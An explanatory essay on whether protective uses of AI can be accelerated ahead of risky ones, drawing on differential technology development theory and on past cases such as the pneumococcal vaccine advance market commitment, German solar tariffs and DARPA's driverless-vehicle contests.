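# Can defensive and beneficial uses of AI be accelerated ahead of risky ones? The evidence from past and current attempts

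## What it means to speed up one use of a technology ahead of another

Differential technology development is the strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The order matters because an invention's usefulness depends on when it arrives. For example, a vaccine can stop an outbreak if it is ready beforehand, but can only limit the damage if it arrives two years later.

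For AI, the strategy is to speed up uses that protect or benefit people, such as finding software flaws so that the software's owners can fix them. The hope is that these uses mature before criminals, hostile states or careless developers can do harm with similar systems. Governments, charities and AI companies already spend money on this kind of targeted acceleration, which means using money, access or rules to try to make one chosen application arrive sooner than it otherwise would. People tried targeted acceleration on vaccines, solar panels and driverless vehicles well before anyone tried it on AI for safety's sake, and those earlier attempts offer evidence about whether the strategy can work.

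### From Bostrom to d/acc

The idea is much older than its name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they taught threatened cities to withstand sieges in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

The term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Nielsen (2024) notes. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for something like a self-replicating machine loose in the natural environment, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could affect the rate of development and perhaps the order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other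 technologies. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as roughly neutral for security, a category that matters a good deal for AI.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They modeled it on climate policy, in which governments promoted low-emission technology to limit the harm from fossil fuels. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and giving preference to those that reduce it, which include safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, defines these three types in his own chapter. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does with a fossil fuel power plant. A defensive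 technology lowers the danger without changing the risky technology. His example is seat belts and airbags, though one could argue that these do modify the car. A substitute gives the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does.

*Differential technology development* (2022) made more modest claims with each version. The first version presented the idea as a "principle" of responsible innovation, the revised abstract presents it as one lens among others, and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the old name. In every version, someone has to foresee which technologies will raise or lower a risk, and someone has to be able to change their timing. The co-authors find both "sometimes viable", a claim about as strong as the history supports. Foresight can fail, as in Sandberg's account of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that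 do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, restated the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls it "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster progress in nearly all technology. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and he credits the 2022 Oxford paper with explaining the underlying principle well. His examples include cleaner indoor air, open-source vaccines and hardened operating systems.

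He adds the condition that protection should not depend on a small group holding great power and using it wisely. Much of what AI companies can offer does not fit this condition well. If a company lets a few trusted organisations use a model before everyone else, for example, the benefit comes from those few having what others lack.

Proponents also disagree about whether speeding up beneficial development is enough. Bostrom and the Oxford group want to slow dangerous development as well. Buterin's first essay asked for no specific slowdown. In *d/acc* (2025), he reports that the criticism he found most compelling was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all the defences, so someone has to slow dangerous development too. In response, he proposed legal liability and, in case that proved too weak, a way to cut the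 world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical period.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, nonetheless prefer acceleration for the practical reasons that it provokes less opposition and needs no consensus. A single funder who sees the value of a protective tool can pay for it, but if a funder abandons a risky project, another may just step in. This is a good argument that acceleration is easier to attempt, though it doesn't show that the attempts succeed.

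### Funding, leads and delays

A funder can pay in two basic ways. Push funding, such as grants and contracts, pays for effort in advance, so the funder bears the loss if the work fails. Pull funding, such as prizes and purchase guarantees, pays only for results, which shifts that risk to the developer. The best-known kind of purchase guarantee is the advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, a product that meets a set specification. Pull funding appeals to funders who are short of money or have little confidence in the developers, but they must specify in advance what counts as success, which is much easier for a vaccine than for, say, a trustworthy AI system.

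In either case, the funder wants to create a lead, which is the time between defenders (or beneficial users) gaining a capability and risky users gaining the same one. A lead is only useful if defenders act during it, and acting takes time too. Deployment time is the time from when a protective tool exists to when it protects the people or systems at risk.

Defences can take many years to deploy. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using the weapon without a code. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed their adoption for many years after they became mandatory, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros. For much of that period, the locks may have protected very little. If a defence takes longer to deploy than its lead over the attack, targets will still be unprotected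 when the attack arrives, even though the defence was developed first.

### Why AI is a hard case

A technique is dual-use if it serves both protective and harmful ends. Many technologies are dual-use to some degree. Seat belts are almost entirely protective, because they do not help anyone crash a car. AI is highly dual-use, because a single general model can find a flaw both for a programmer who wants to repair it and for a thief who wants to break in. Most of the cost of building the model serves both uses. Sandberg expects differential technology development to work best where the protective technology acts directly on the harm and improves on an existing technical core, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed.

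A second difficulty is that AI keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how this affects who gains access to which capabilities, and when. In the model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute, the computing power used to build it. Better chips give more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation. For machine learning chips, operations per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given score every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would cut the cost of a given score about 3.6-fold a year, or about 160-fold over four years. The actual drop was similar. Training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard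 collection of test photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Falling costs have two effects at once. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less money. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance for everyone, including the biggest spenders.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and a "Capability X". As costs fall, a large investor can train a model with Capability X first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the large investor has a considerably better model. So dangerous capabilities do spread to everyone, but developers of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, usually encounter them first and can use the time before others catch up for defence. A defender with access to the large investor's model has a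 short lead over a hostile state and a longer one over a lone criminal.

This model is conceptual, and the slopes of its curves have not been measured. Its simple form assumes that every actor uses only AI models it has trained itself, an assumption Pilz and colleagues later relax. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change it without paying to train it. Theft of the parameters has much the same result. But the largest developers have also raised their spending much faster than others, which lengthens their lead. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023.

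Some capabilities also have a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else caught up. If a dangerous capability reaches such a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having a better version than attackers, although Pilz and colleagues point out that the richer side could still run more copies. They also warn that a better model may not be enough in some fields, especially biology, where a very capable protein model may find no cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Scholars dispute whether the balance between attack and defence ever shifts permanently.

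General capability diffusion is the spread of all-purpose AI ability to everyone through better public models, falling prices and downloadable models. It threatens any lead one use has over another and makes success hard to measure, because it improves protective tools whether or not anyone pays for them.

### Four questions for each case

The record of an attempt at targeted acceleration should answer four questions.

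1. Did the target speed up, against a counterfactual?
2. Did it gain a lead over the risky use?
3. How long did the lead last?
4. Did the intervention also speed up the risk?

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. The usual way to estimate it is to look at a similar case that did not receive the money or the access. Suppose a charity funds a flaw-finding tool, and within a year the tool finds twice as many flaws. If a rival tool without the grant improved just as much, because both run on the same public model and that model got better, then the grant achieved little or nothing.

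Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several reasons why funding an application may do little to speed it up. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, a grant may displace investment that the market would have supplied anyway, or automation may soon make the same work very cheap to repeat. They advise funders to look for applications that the market neglects and for work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments whose speed is limited by biological processes.

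Even if a defensive or beneficial use does speed up, it may not get ahead of the risky use, which may have started ahead or sped up just as much. Evidence about the risky use is often poorer because most attackers, unlike developers of protective tools, do not publish their results.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that very strong and long-lasting boosts are generally out of reach. A short boost can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or if early progress makes later progress easier. In the first version of its paper, the Oxford group held that the approach may help even late in the spread of a harmful technology, when a lead is no longer possible. So a lead that ran out may still have succeeded, depending on what defenders got done before it ended.

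The last question is whether speeding up a beneficial use also speeds up risky ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt distinguish tools that are peripheral to AI progress, such as software that helps people negotiate, from tools that automate research. They expect a negotiation tool to have very little effect on how fast AI as a whole advances. Automating research in one area could make it easier to automate in others, including dangerous ones, and a funder should then weigh that drawback against the benefit. Dual-use tools can help risky uses more directly, since publishing a better tool for finding software flaws gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time.

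### What a lead is worth

A small calculation shows how lead and deployment time work together. Take a stock of known vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software that an attacker could use. Each month defenders fix a share *f* of those still open, and attackers catch up after *L* months. After one month a share of 1 − *f* is still open, after two months (1 − *f*)², and on the day the attackers arrive

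share still open = (1 − *f*)^*L*

If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month and have a five-month lead, 59% of the flaws are still open when the lead ends. If they fix 30% a month, 17% are still open. At the slower rate, reaching 17% would take a lead of about 17 months. In this example, tripling the rate of repair reduces the open flaws as much as an extra year of lead would. That matters to a funder, who may have no influence over when attackers catch up but can often pay for more people to write, test and install repairs.

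The formula ignores, among other things, that new flaws keep appearing. If defenders start with 1,000 known flaws and learn of 50 more each month, about 795 are open after five months at the 10% rate and about 307 at the 30% rate. At the 10% rate, the number never falls below 500 however long the lead, because at that point defenders fix 50 flaws a month and learn of 50 more. The formula also ignores differences in severity. An attacker may need only one way in, so a single serious flaw in a hospital's network can be more dangerous than 300 trivial ones.

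*f* is also unlikely to stay constant. Defenders tend to fix the easy flaws early, and some old devices never receive updates, so the curve flattens out well above zero. Attackers also arrive at different times. The formula covers only the flaws that defenders know about, and attackers who catch up may find others. Repairs can even help attackers, who can compare the software before and after a repair to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who has not yet installed the new version.

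## Guaranteed demand for pneumococcal vaccines and solar panels

Vaccine makers cannot recover the cost of a factory from customers who have almost no money, so new vaccines have usually reached poor countries many years after rich ones. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, as the pilot for the advance market commitment, to shorten that delay for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Germany had similarly guaranteed a fixed price for solar electricity for 20 years, starting in 2000. Both promises were pull funding, and both products then spread quickly, though economists still disagree about how much of the spread was due to the promises.

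### How the vaccine commitment worked

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to encourage research on vaccines for diseases such as malaria. A working group turned to pneumococcal disease instead, because it was very deadly and a programme could show results quickly, according to *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* by Snyder, Begor and Berndt. Rich countries had had a vaccine since 2000, but it was expensive and did not cover some strains common in poor countries. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already had broader vaccines in late-stage trials.

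The commitment was meant to solve what economists call a hold-up problem. A company has to build its factory before it negotiates a price with buyers. Once the factory exists, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose, which leaves nothing to pay for the factory. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. If donors commit to a price beforehand, the company can invest with less fear of losing its money.

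Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, set a target of 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer signs a ten-year contract to supply part of that target at no more than $3.50 a dose, known as the tail price. In return, it gets the same share of the $1.5 billion fund, paid as an extra $3.50 on each dose it sells until its share runs out.

In March 2010, for example, GSK committed to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so GSK earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this tops up the price of about 64 million of the 300 million doses GSK would supply over ten years. For the poorest countries, which pay $0.20 towards each dose, the price breaks down as follows.

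| Who pays | First 64 million doses | Remaining 236 million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Country | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Gavi | $3.30 | $3.30 |
| Advance market commitment fund | $3.50 | – |
| GSK receives | $7.00 | $3.50 |

Over the whole contract, GSK would receive an average of $4.25 a dose. The tail price is meant to cover the cost of making each dose, and the top-up is meant to help pay for the factory and the research.

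A late but important addition to the design limited each company's share of the fund according to its promised output. In a simulation by Snyder and colleagues, a single manufacturer without this limit supplies only 55 million doses a year, because it saves money by building a small factory and still collects the entire $1.5 billion, just more slowly. With the limit, it supplies all 200 million doses, and the net benefit to society rises from $1.7 billion to $9.1 billion. But the limit also makes the scheme more fragile. If the fixed cost of capacity is $10 a dose instead of the assumed $4, the manufacturer supplies nothing, compared with 32 million doses without the limit.

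Donors guaranteed the vaccine companies a price but only a small part of the demand, so the companies had to trust Gavi's forecasts for the quantity. Under the contracts, the companies had to supply up to the agreed amount, but the buyer had to take only 20% of a year's supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For GSK's first contract, that comes to 13.5 million doses out of 300 million. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) reports that manufacturers said they considered guarantees of this size irrelevant.

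### Children vaccinated, and the comparison with rotavirus

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that after ten years there were three suitable vaccines, and that immunising more than 150 million children had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the full course, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. All three economists had helped to design the scheme, so they are not neutral judges of it, but they acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual to show how much of the vaccines' effect was due to the commitment.

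As a substitute, they used the rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a common cause of severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for it over roughly the same years, but with no advance market commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by global coverage and tracked how fast the ratio rose. The ratio reached one almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

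To estimate how many children that gap represents, they multiplied each year's difference between the two ratios by worldwide pneumococcal vaccine coverage and by the number of infants in Gavi's countries, then added up the years. Had the pneumococcal vaccine spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it by 2018. About 143 million had been immunised under the scheme by then, so by this comparison nearly half of them were reached because of the faster rollout. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life gained per dose, vaccinating those 67 million children added over 12 million years of healthy life.

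The rollout of rotavirus vaccine was not unusually slow. Boston Consulting Group counted 53 Gavi countries that introduced the pneumococcal vaccine in its first six years, against 19 for rotavirus vaccine and 19 for the vaccine against Hib, another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. But the pneumococcal vaccine had advantages besides the commitment. An earlier programme had spent years making health ministries aware of the disease, WHO had strongly recommended the vaccine, and 26 countries applied for it before the scheme had approved a single product. By March 2015, Gavi had also added more than $1.18 billion of its own money to the $851 million paid out by the commitment fund. The 67 million figure therefore includes the effect of every difference between this vaccine and rotavirus vaccine, and is probably best read as an upper estimate of the commitment's effect on rollout.

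Gavi's second evaluation, which used rotavirus, Hib and human papillomavirus vaccines as comparisons, reached a similar but more cautious view. It concluded that the scheme sped up adoption and probably raised coverage, but that demand might well have been high anyway because the disease kills so many children. Most officials in the countries concerned had not heard of the commitment, understandably, since it was an offer to manufacturers.

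### More factories than inventions

The founders' first stated objective was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines, but there is little sign that they did. GSK's and Pfizer's products were already in late trials when donors chose the disease, and both became available about when the companies had expected before the scheme existed. The evaluators found no evidence that the scheme sped up any of the other candidates. The French edition of their report, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), notes that the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, reached the market in 2020, five years later than planned. The Serum Institute had also received grants from the Gates Foundation, so push funding partly paid for this vaccine.

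The companies did make one smaller innovation for Gavi's countries. They developed four-dose vials, which take up less refrigerator space and cost less to fill per dose than the single-dose syringes they had been selling in most markets. The vials required new formulations and clinical studies.

The effect on factories is easier to see, though it is hard to separate from what the companies would have built anyway. Supply to Gavi's countries grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million between them, but Gavi's evaluators found that the companies had planned at least part of this before the launch. GSK decided to build its Singapore plant in 2004, a year before anyone announced a pilot. But GSK said its decision assumed sales to Gavi's countries at prices close to what the scheme later paid, and Pfizer said that demand from the scheme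 had prompted its $200 million investment in an Irish plant in 2011. So the commitment probably led both companies to add some extra capacity, Pfizer more than GSK.

Between 2012 and 2014, vaccine supply fell short by up to 29 million doses. The shortage delayed the vaccine in an estimated 23 countries, and as many as 26 million children were born without access to it. Production problems were the main cause, but UNICEF, which signed the contracts on Gavi's behalf, had also held back part of the forecast demand in each of its early tenders. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* explains that the aim was to leave room for new manufacturers and lower prices. GSK and Pfizer told Boston Consulting Group that they could not justify building capacity beyond the volume they had been awarded. The donors wanted vaccine quickly as well as later competition, but the money they reserved for that competition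 slowed the early supply.

Inaccurate demand forecasts also caused problems. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) blames the early shortages on forecasts that were too low, while Gavi's second evaluation found that forecasts were persistently too high and that manufacturers stopped believing them. Both could be right, but about different years. By 2015 the gap between contracted and shipped doses came mostly from countries ordering less than expected. Because the scheme's purchase guarantees were so small, manufacturers that distrusted the forecasts had little else to base their plans on.

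Even with this help, deployment was slow. India, which has by far the most children of any eligible country, did not start until 2017, and then in only five states. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the $0.20 country payment would have been worthwhile if it had offered even a 9% chance of bringing India in from the start. *Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement by Secure PCV Collaborators, reports that India has reached 97% coverage and that 71% of the world's infants got three doses in 2025. But 23 low- and middle-income countries, including China, still do not offer the vaccine. The pull money also covered only part of the cost. Gavi spent $1.47 billion on the vaccine between 2021 and 2025, almost as much as the original fund, according to its *The fight against pneumonia in five charts*.

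### Did donors pay too much?

MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that 82% of the fund, or $1.238 billion, went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines close to market. The Serum Institute got 5%, and one of its executives said he had always expected "maybe a few crumbs". MSF argues that price, not a lack of research, kept the existing vaccine from poor children. The designers knew little about manufacturing costs when they set the $3.50 price ceiling, and MSF thinks a lower one might have been enough. It also objects that the scheme did nothing to transfer the technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

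The price history partly supports this criticism. Pfizer's tail price fell only from $3.50 in 2010 to $2.90 in 2019, and GSK's to $3.05. When the Serum Institute entered in 2020, it charged $2.00, and it now offers the vaccine at $1.55. The arrival of a third supplier lowered the price more than nearly ten years of contracts with the first two. Countries too rich for Gavi's support paid much more. MSF (2020) put the cost at up to $80 a child in some middle-income countries, compared with about $9 in the poorest.

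Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which a company would agree to take part, which may be much higher than its manufacturing cost. A company has to recover the cost of its factory, and it may also fear that a low price in Kenya will lead richer customers to demand the same. Donors did not know this lowest price, and it was far worse to offer too little and leave children without the vaccine than to offer too much and waste some money.

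Their appendix estimates what risk of refusal would have been worth taking if donors had offered $2.00 instead of $3.50 and spent the savings on other health programmes. If those programmes bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries and WHO's threshold for "highly cost-effective", the lower offer would have been worthwhile only if the chance that companies refused it was below 1.5%. If the programmes bought a healthy year for $150, donors could have accepted a risk of up to 25%. The argument therefore depends on what else the money could have bought. The vaccine itself cost about $83 per healthy year at the initial prices, and a donor who knew of other programmes that cost-effective would have had reason to bargain much harder.

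The economists also accept part of the criticism. Both companies stayed in the scheme when the price fell to $2.90, even though one probably had much higher costs than the other, so at least one would probably have joined for less. This seems right. Funders often pay more than they need to when they use pull funding for a nearly finished product, because by then the companies know their costs fairly well and the funder does not.

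### Solar panels: German demand and Chinese factories

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 set a feed-in tariff, which required grid operators to buy electricity at a fixed price for 20 years from anyone who put solar panels on a roof or in a field. The first tariff was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what a household paid for ordinary electricity. Tariffs for new installations fell each year, which rewarded people who built early and put pressure on manufacturers to cut costs. Consumers paid for the whole scheme through a surcharge on their electricity bills.

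Unlike the vaccine fund, the tariff had no fixed budget once the government lifted an early limit on the number of installations. Germany's solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to more than 30 in 2012, roughly a third of the world's total. Towards the end of that period, panel prices fell faster than the tariffs, so investors rushed to lock in generous 20-year contracts. These contracts committed German consumers to paying tens of billions of euros for panels that would have cost far less a few years later.

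German manufacturers expanded first, but Chinese ones soon overtook them. Companies such as Suntech, founded in 2001, bought equipment from Western suppliers, sold most of their panels to Europe, and got cheap land and credit from local governments and state banks. Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. The International Energy Agency found in its *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) that China had invested more than $50 billion in new solar manufacturing since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and held a share of over 80% in every stage of production. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), the energy researcher Gregory Nemet describes how American research produced the early technology, Germany created a large market and China learned to manufacture at scale, a sequence that no government planned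 as a whole.

*Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (International Renewable Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down 90% from 41.7 cents in 2010. By the agency's count, the world added about 450 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, more than ten times the total capacity that existed in 2010. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024.

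### The learning curve, and what it leaves out

The usual explanation for the fall in cost is the learning curve, which relates the cost of a product to how much of it manufacturers have ever made. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubled. For solar panels that percentage, the learning rate, has been about 20%. After *d* doublings, then,

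cost = starting cost × 0.8^*d*

One doubling of output cuts the cost to 80% of the original, and ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, cut it to 11%. Early doublings are cheap because doubling a tiny industry takes few panels. The case for subsidising a young technology is that early buyers pay a high price for only a small quantity, and all later buyers pay less.

The curve roughly fits the history. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,860 in 2024, which is five and a half doublings. At a 20% drop per doubling, the cost should have fallen by 71%, but the cost of solar electricity fell by 90%. Part of the difference is that electricity costs also depend on construction, interest rates and how much light each panel converts. Still, accumulated output was clearly not the only cause of the decline.

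A more serious problem with using the curve to justify subsidies is that higher output may not be what lowered the cost. Output can also rise as cost falls because cheaper panels sell better, or because science advances every year while the market happens to grow. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, the economist William Nordhaus (2014) showed that price and output data alone cannot separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway, and that estimates which ignore this tend to exaggerate learning.

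*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American military production in the Second World War to separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of costs on demand. The United States ordered enormous quantities of aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper, and costs still fell. The paper attributes about half of the fall to growing production experience and half to a trend that would have continued regardless. If solar is similar, a subsidy that doubles output reduces costs, but by less than the simple learning curve suggests.

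Studies of solar panels have tried to separate the causes of the fall in cost. Nemet (2006), in *Beyond the Learning Curve*, attributed 43% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30% to more efficient panels and 12% to cheaper silicon. He found that manufacturing experience explained little of the change in these factors. Much of the efficiency gain came from laboratories, for example, and the silicon was a by-product of the computer chip industry. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, extended the period to 2012. They found that public and private research mattered most over the whole period, but economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001, when the German market took off. In their account, subsidies for buyers worked mainly by making larger factories and more private research worthwhile.

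In *Demanding Innovation* (2023), Todd Gerarden modelled how competing solar manufacturers respond to subsidies. He estimated that subsidies to buyers raised worldwide adoption by 49% between 2010 and 2015, leaving aside their effect on innovation, and that counting this effect increases the wider benefits by at least 22%. Because manufacturers sell worldwide, a subsidy in one country also led to more solar in others. This evidence is stronger than any available for the vaccine scheme's effect on research, but it relies on a model of what companies would have done without subsidies such as Germany's tariffs, because that can't be observed directly.

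### Why a temporary push can have a lasting effect

Solar needed Germany's original tariffs only for a time. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012) explains how a temporary subsidy can permanently change which technology dominates. In its model, scientists choose to improve either clean or dirty technology, depending on which is more profitable. Each improvement builds on earlier ones in the same field. A field that is ahead offers a larger market and a better starting point, so it attracts more research and gets further ahead, a process economists call path dependence.

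Leaving aside differences in how easy research is in each field, the profit from clean research compared with dirty research is roughly

(clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here α is the share of income that goes to machines. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty energy when relative prices change. Suppose α is one third and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. If ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3 and clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. If ε is 10, the exponent is 6 and clean research earns less than 2% as much. In both cases, without intervention, scientists keep improving the dirty technology and the gap widens.

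A subsidy for clean research, combined with a carbon tax, can offset clean technology's disadvantage until it is ahead. The same formula then favours clean research, and the government can stop intervening. If the government delays, the eventual intervention has to be larger or last longer, because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. But this works only if the two technologies are good substitutes. If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative, research flows towards whichever field is behind, and a temporary push has no such lasting effect.

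*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) found evidence of path dependence in the car industry. It examined patents from several thousand companies and sorted them into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Companies facing higher fuel prices filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, and a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents. Companies also did more clean research if they had done more of it before, or if their inventors worked in places where a lot of it was done. The same was true of dirty research, so the industry's long history with combustion engines slowed its shift to clean technology.

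A company's past patents may partly reflect lasting traits, such as a founder who likes electric cars, and the study's statistical controls can't fully rule this out. But governments set fuel taxes for many reasons unrelated to any one company's research, so companies' response to fuel prices is fairly convincing evidence that the direction of research can be changed.

### Two limits on the comparison

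Specifying the product in advance caused little trouble in these two cases. Donors could write down which pneumococcal strains a vaccine had to cover, and an independent committee could check that it did. Germany's task was even easier, because a meter can count kilowatt-hours and the law did not need to say how a panel should work. Specifying a product is harder when it is further from being developed. Kremer and colleagues suggest making countries pay a small part of the price, so that donors do not buy something that meets the specification but that nobody wants. They also warn that rewarding several manufacturers, as the pneumococcal scheme did, weakens the incentive to be first when no product exists yet.

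Donors are under pressure to guarantee purchases of products that would have arrived anyway. A company with an almost finished product has good reason to lobby for a guarantee and for a specification that suits it, and politicians prefer a success while they are still in office. Anyone proposing purchase guarantees for protective AI would face the same pressures.

The other limit is that defensive tools do not replace attack tools, whereas solar power reduces emissions by replacing coal and gas. Once solar power is cheaper, even a utility that does not care about the climate has a reason to switch, and each switch takes money away from coal and gas. This is what a high ε means, and it is why a temporary subsidy can be enough. A hospital that buys better software for finding vulnerabilities has fewer openings to attack, but however cheap that software gets, a criminal has no reason to buy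 it in place of his attack tools. Vaccines are closer to defensive tools in this respect, since they protect people without replacing the bacterium. Strains that the vaccines do not cover have spread in many vaccinated populations, but this took years, while a human attacker can change methods in days.

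## Prize contests and the driverless vehicle

The vaccine fund and the German tariff paid suppliers for each dose or kilowatt-hour delivered. A prize usually pays for a demonstration, which costs the funder far less but does not guarantee that anyone will buy the product afterwards. Between 2004 and 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department, held three contests for driverless vehicles. It hoped these vehicles would eventually replace soldiers in dangerous work such as supply convoys, but the contests helped the robotaxi industry much more than the army.

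### Three races

In its defence authorisation act for 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The purpose, according to Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*, was to get military personnel out of danger. Congress also allowed DARPA to award cash prizes, and in 2003 the agency decided to use them to pursue this goal. DARPA (2006) told Congress it wanted to reach people outside the existing community of vehicle researchers.

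In the first two contests, a vehicle had to cross a desert course in under ten hours without a driver or remote control, and the fastest would win the whole prize. In 2005 DARPA revealed the exact route only two hours before the start, so teams could not rehearse it. They also could not charge their costs to a government contract.

| Contest | Prize money | Applicants | Starters | Course | Best result |
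|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | $1 million | 106 | 15 | 142 miles of desert | 7.5 miles |
| October 2005 | $2 million | 195 | 23 | 132 miles of desert | Finished in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | $3.5 million | 89 | 11 | Nearly 60 miles of streets with traffic | Finished in about 4 hours 10 minutes |

In the first race, one vehicle crashed into a fence, some never moved, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, took a hairpin turn too fast. Nobody won the prize, so DARPA doubled it and held a second race 19 months later. This time five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford University team had fitted with lasers, a camera and radar. It beat Carnegie Mellon's best entry by 11 minutes.

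The 2007 contest took place on the streets of a closed air base in California. Driverless vehicles had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions among 30 cars driven by professionals. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that 150 officials judged the driverless vehicles against the state's driver handbook. Six of them finished. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

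DARPA had also offered 11 of the 2007 teams up to $1 million each for development, so the last contest combined push and pull funding. Five of the six finishers came from those 11 teams. The grants may not be the reason, because DARPA had chosen the teams on the strength of their proposals.

### From supply convoys to taxis

The army fell far short of the 2015 target. DARPA had expected technology from the contests to be used in Future Combat Systems, a large army modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Oshkosh, a truck manufacturer whose TerraMax was the fifth vehicle to finish in 2005, transferred its technology to an army supply truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. Eight years later, DARPA (2014) still listed only development efforts, including an unmanned TerraMax for the Marine Corps. Soldiers on the roads of Iraq and Afghanistan got most of their extra protection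 from armour, after the Pentagon spent tens of billions of dollars on mine-resistant trucks.

The contests also did not match the target well. Congress had asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", which would have allowed a distant operator, but DARPA's rules required full autonomy. And the target counted combat vehicles, while DARPA chose the 2005 route to represent a resupply mission. A thousand driverless supply trucks would have saved lives but might not have counted toward the target.

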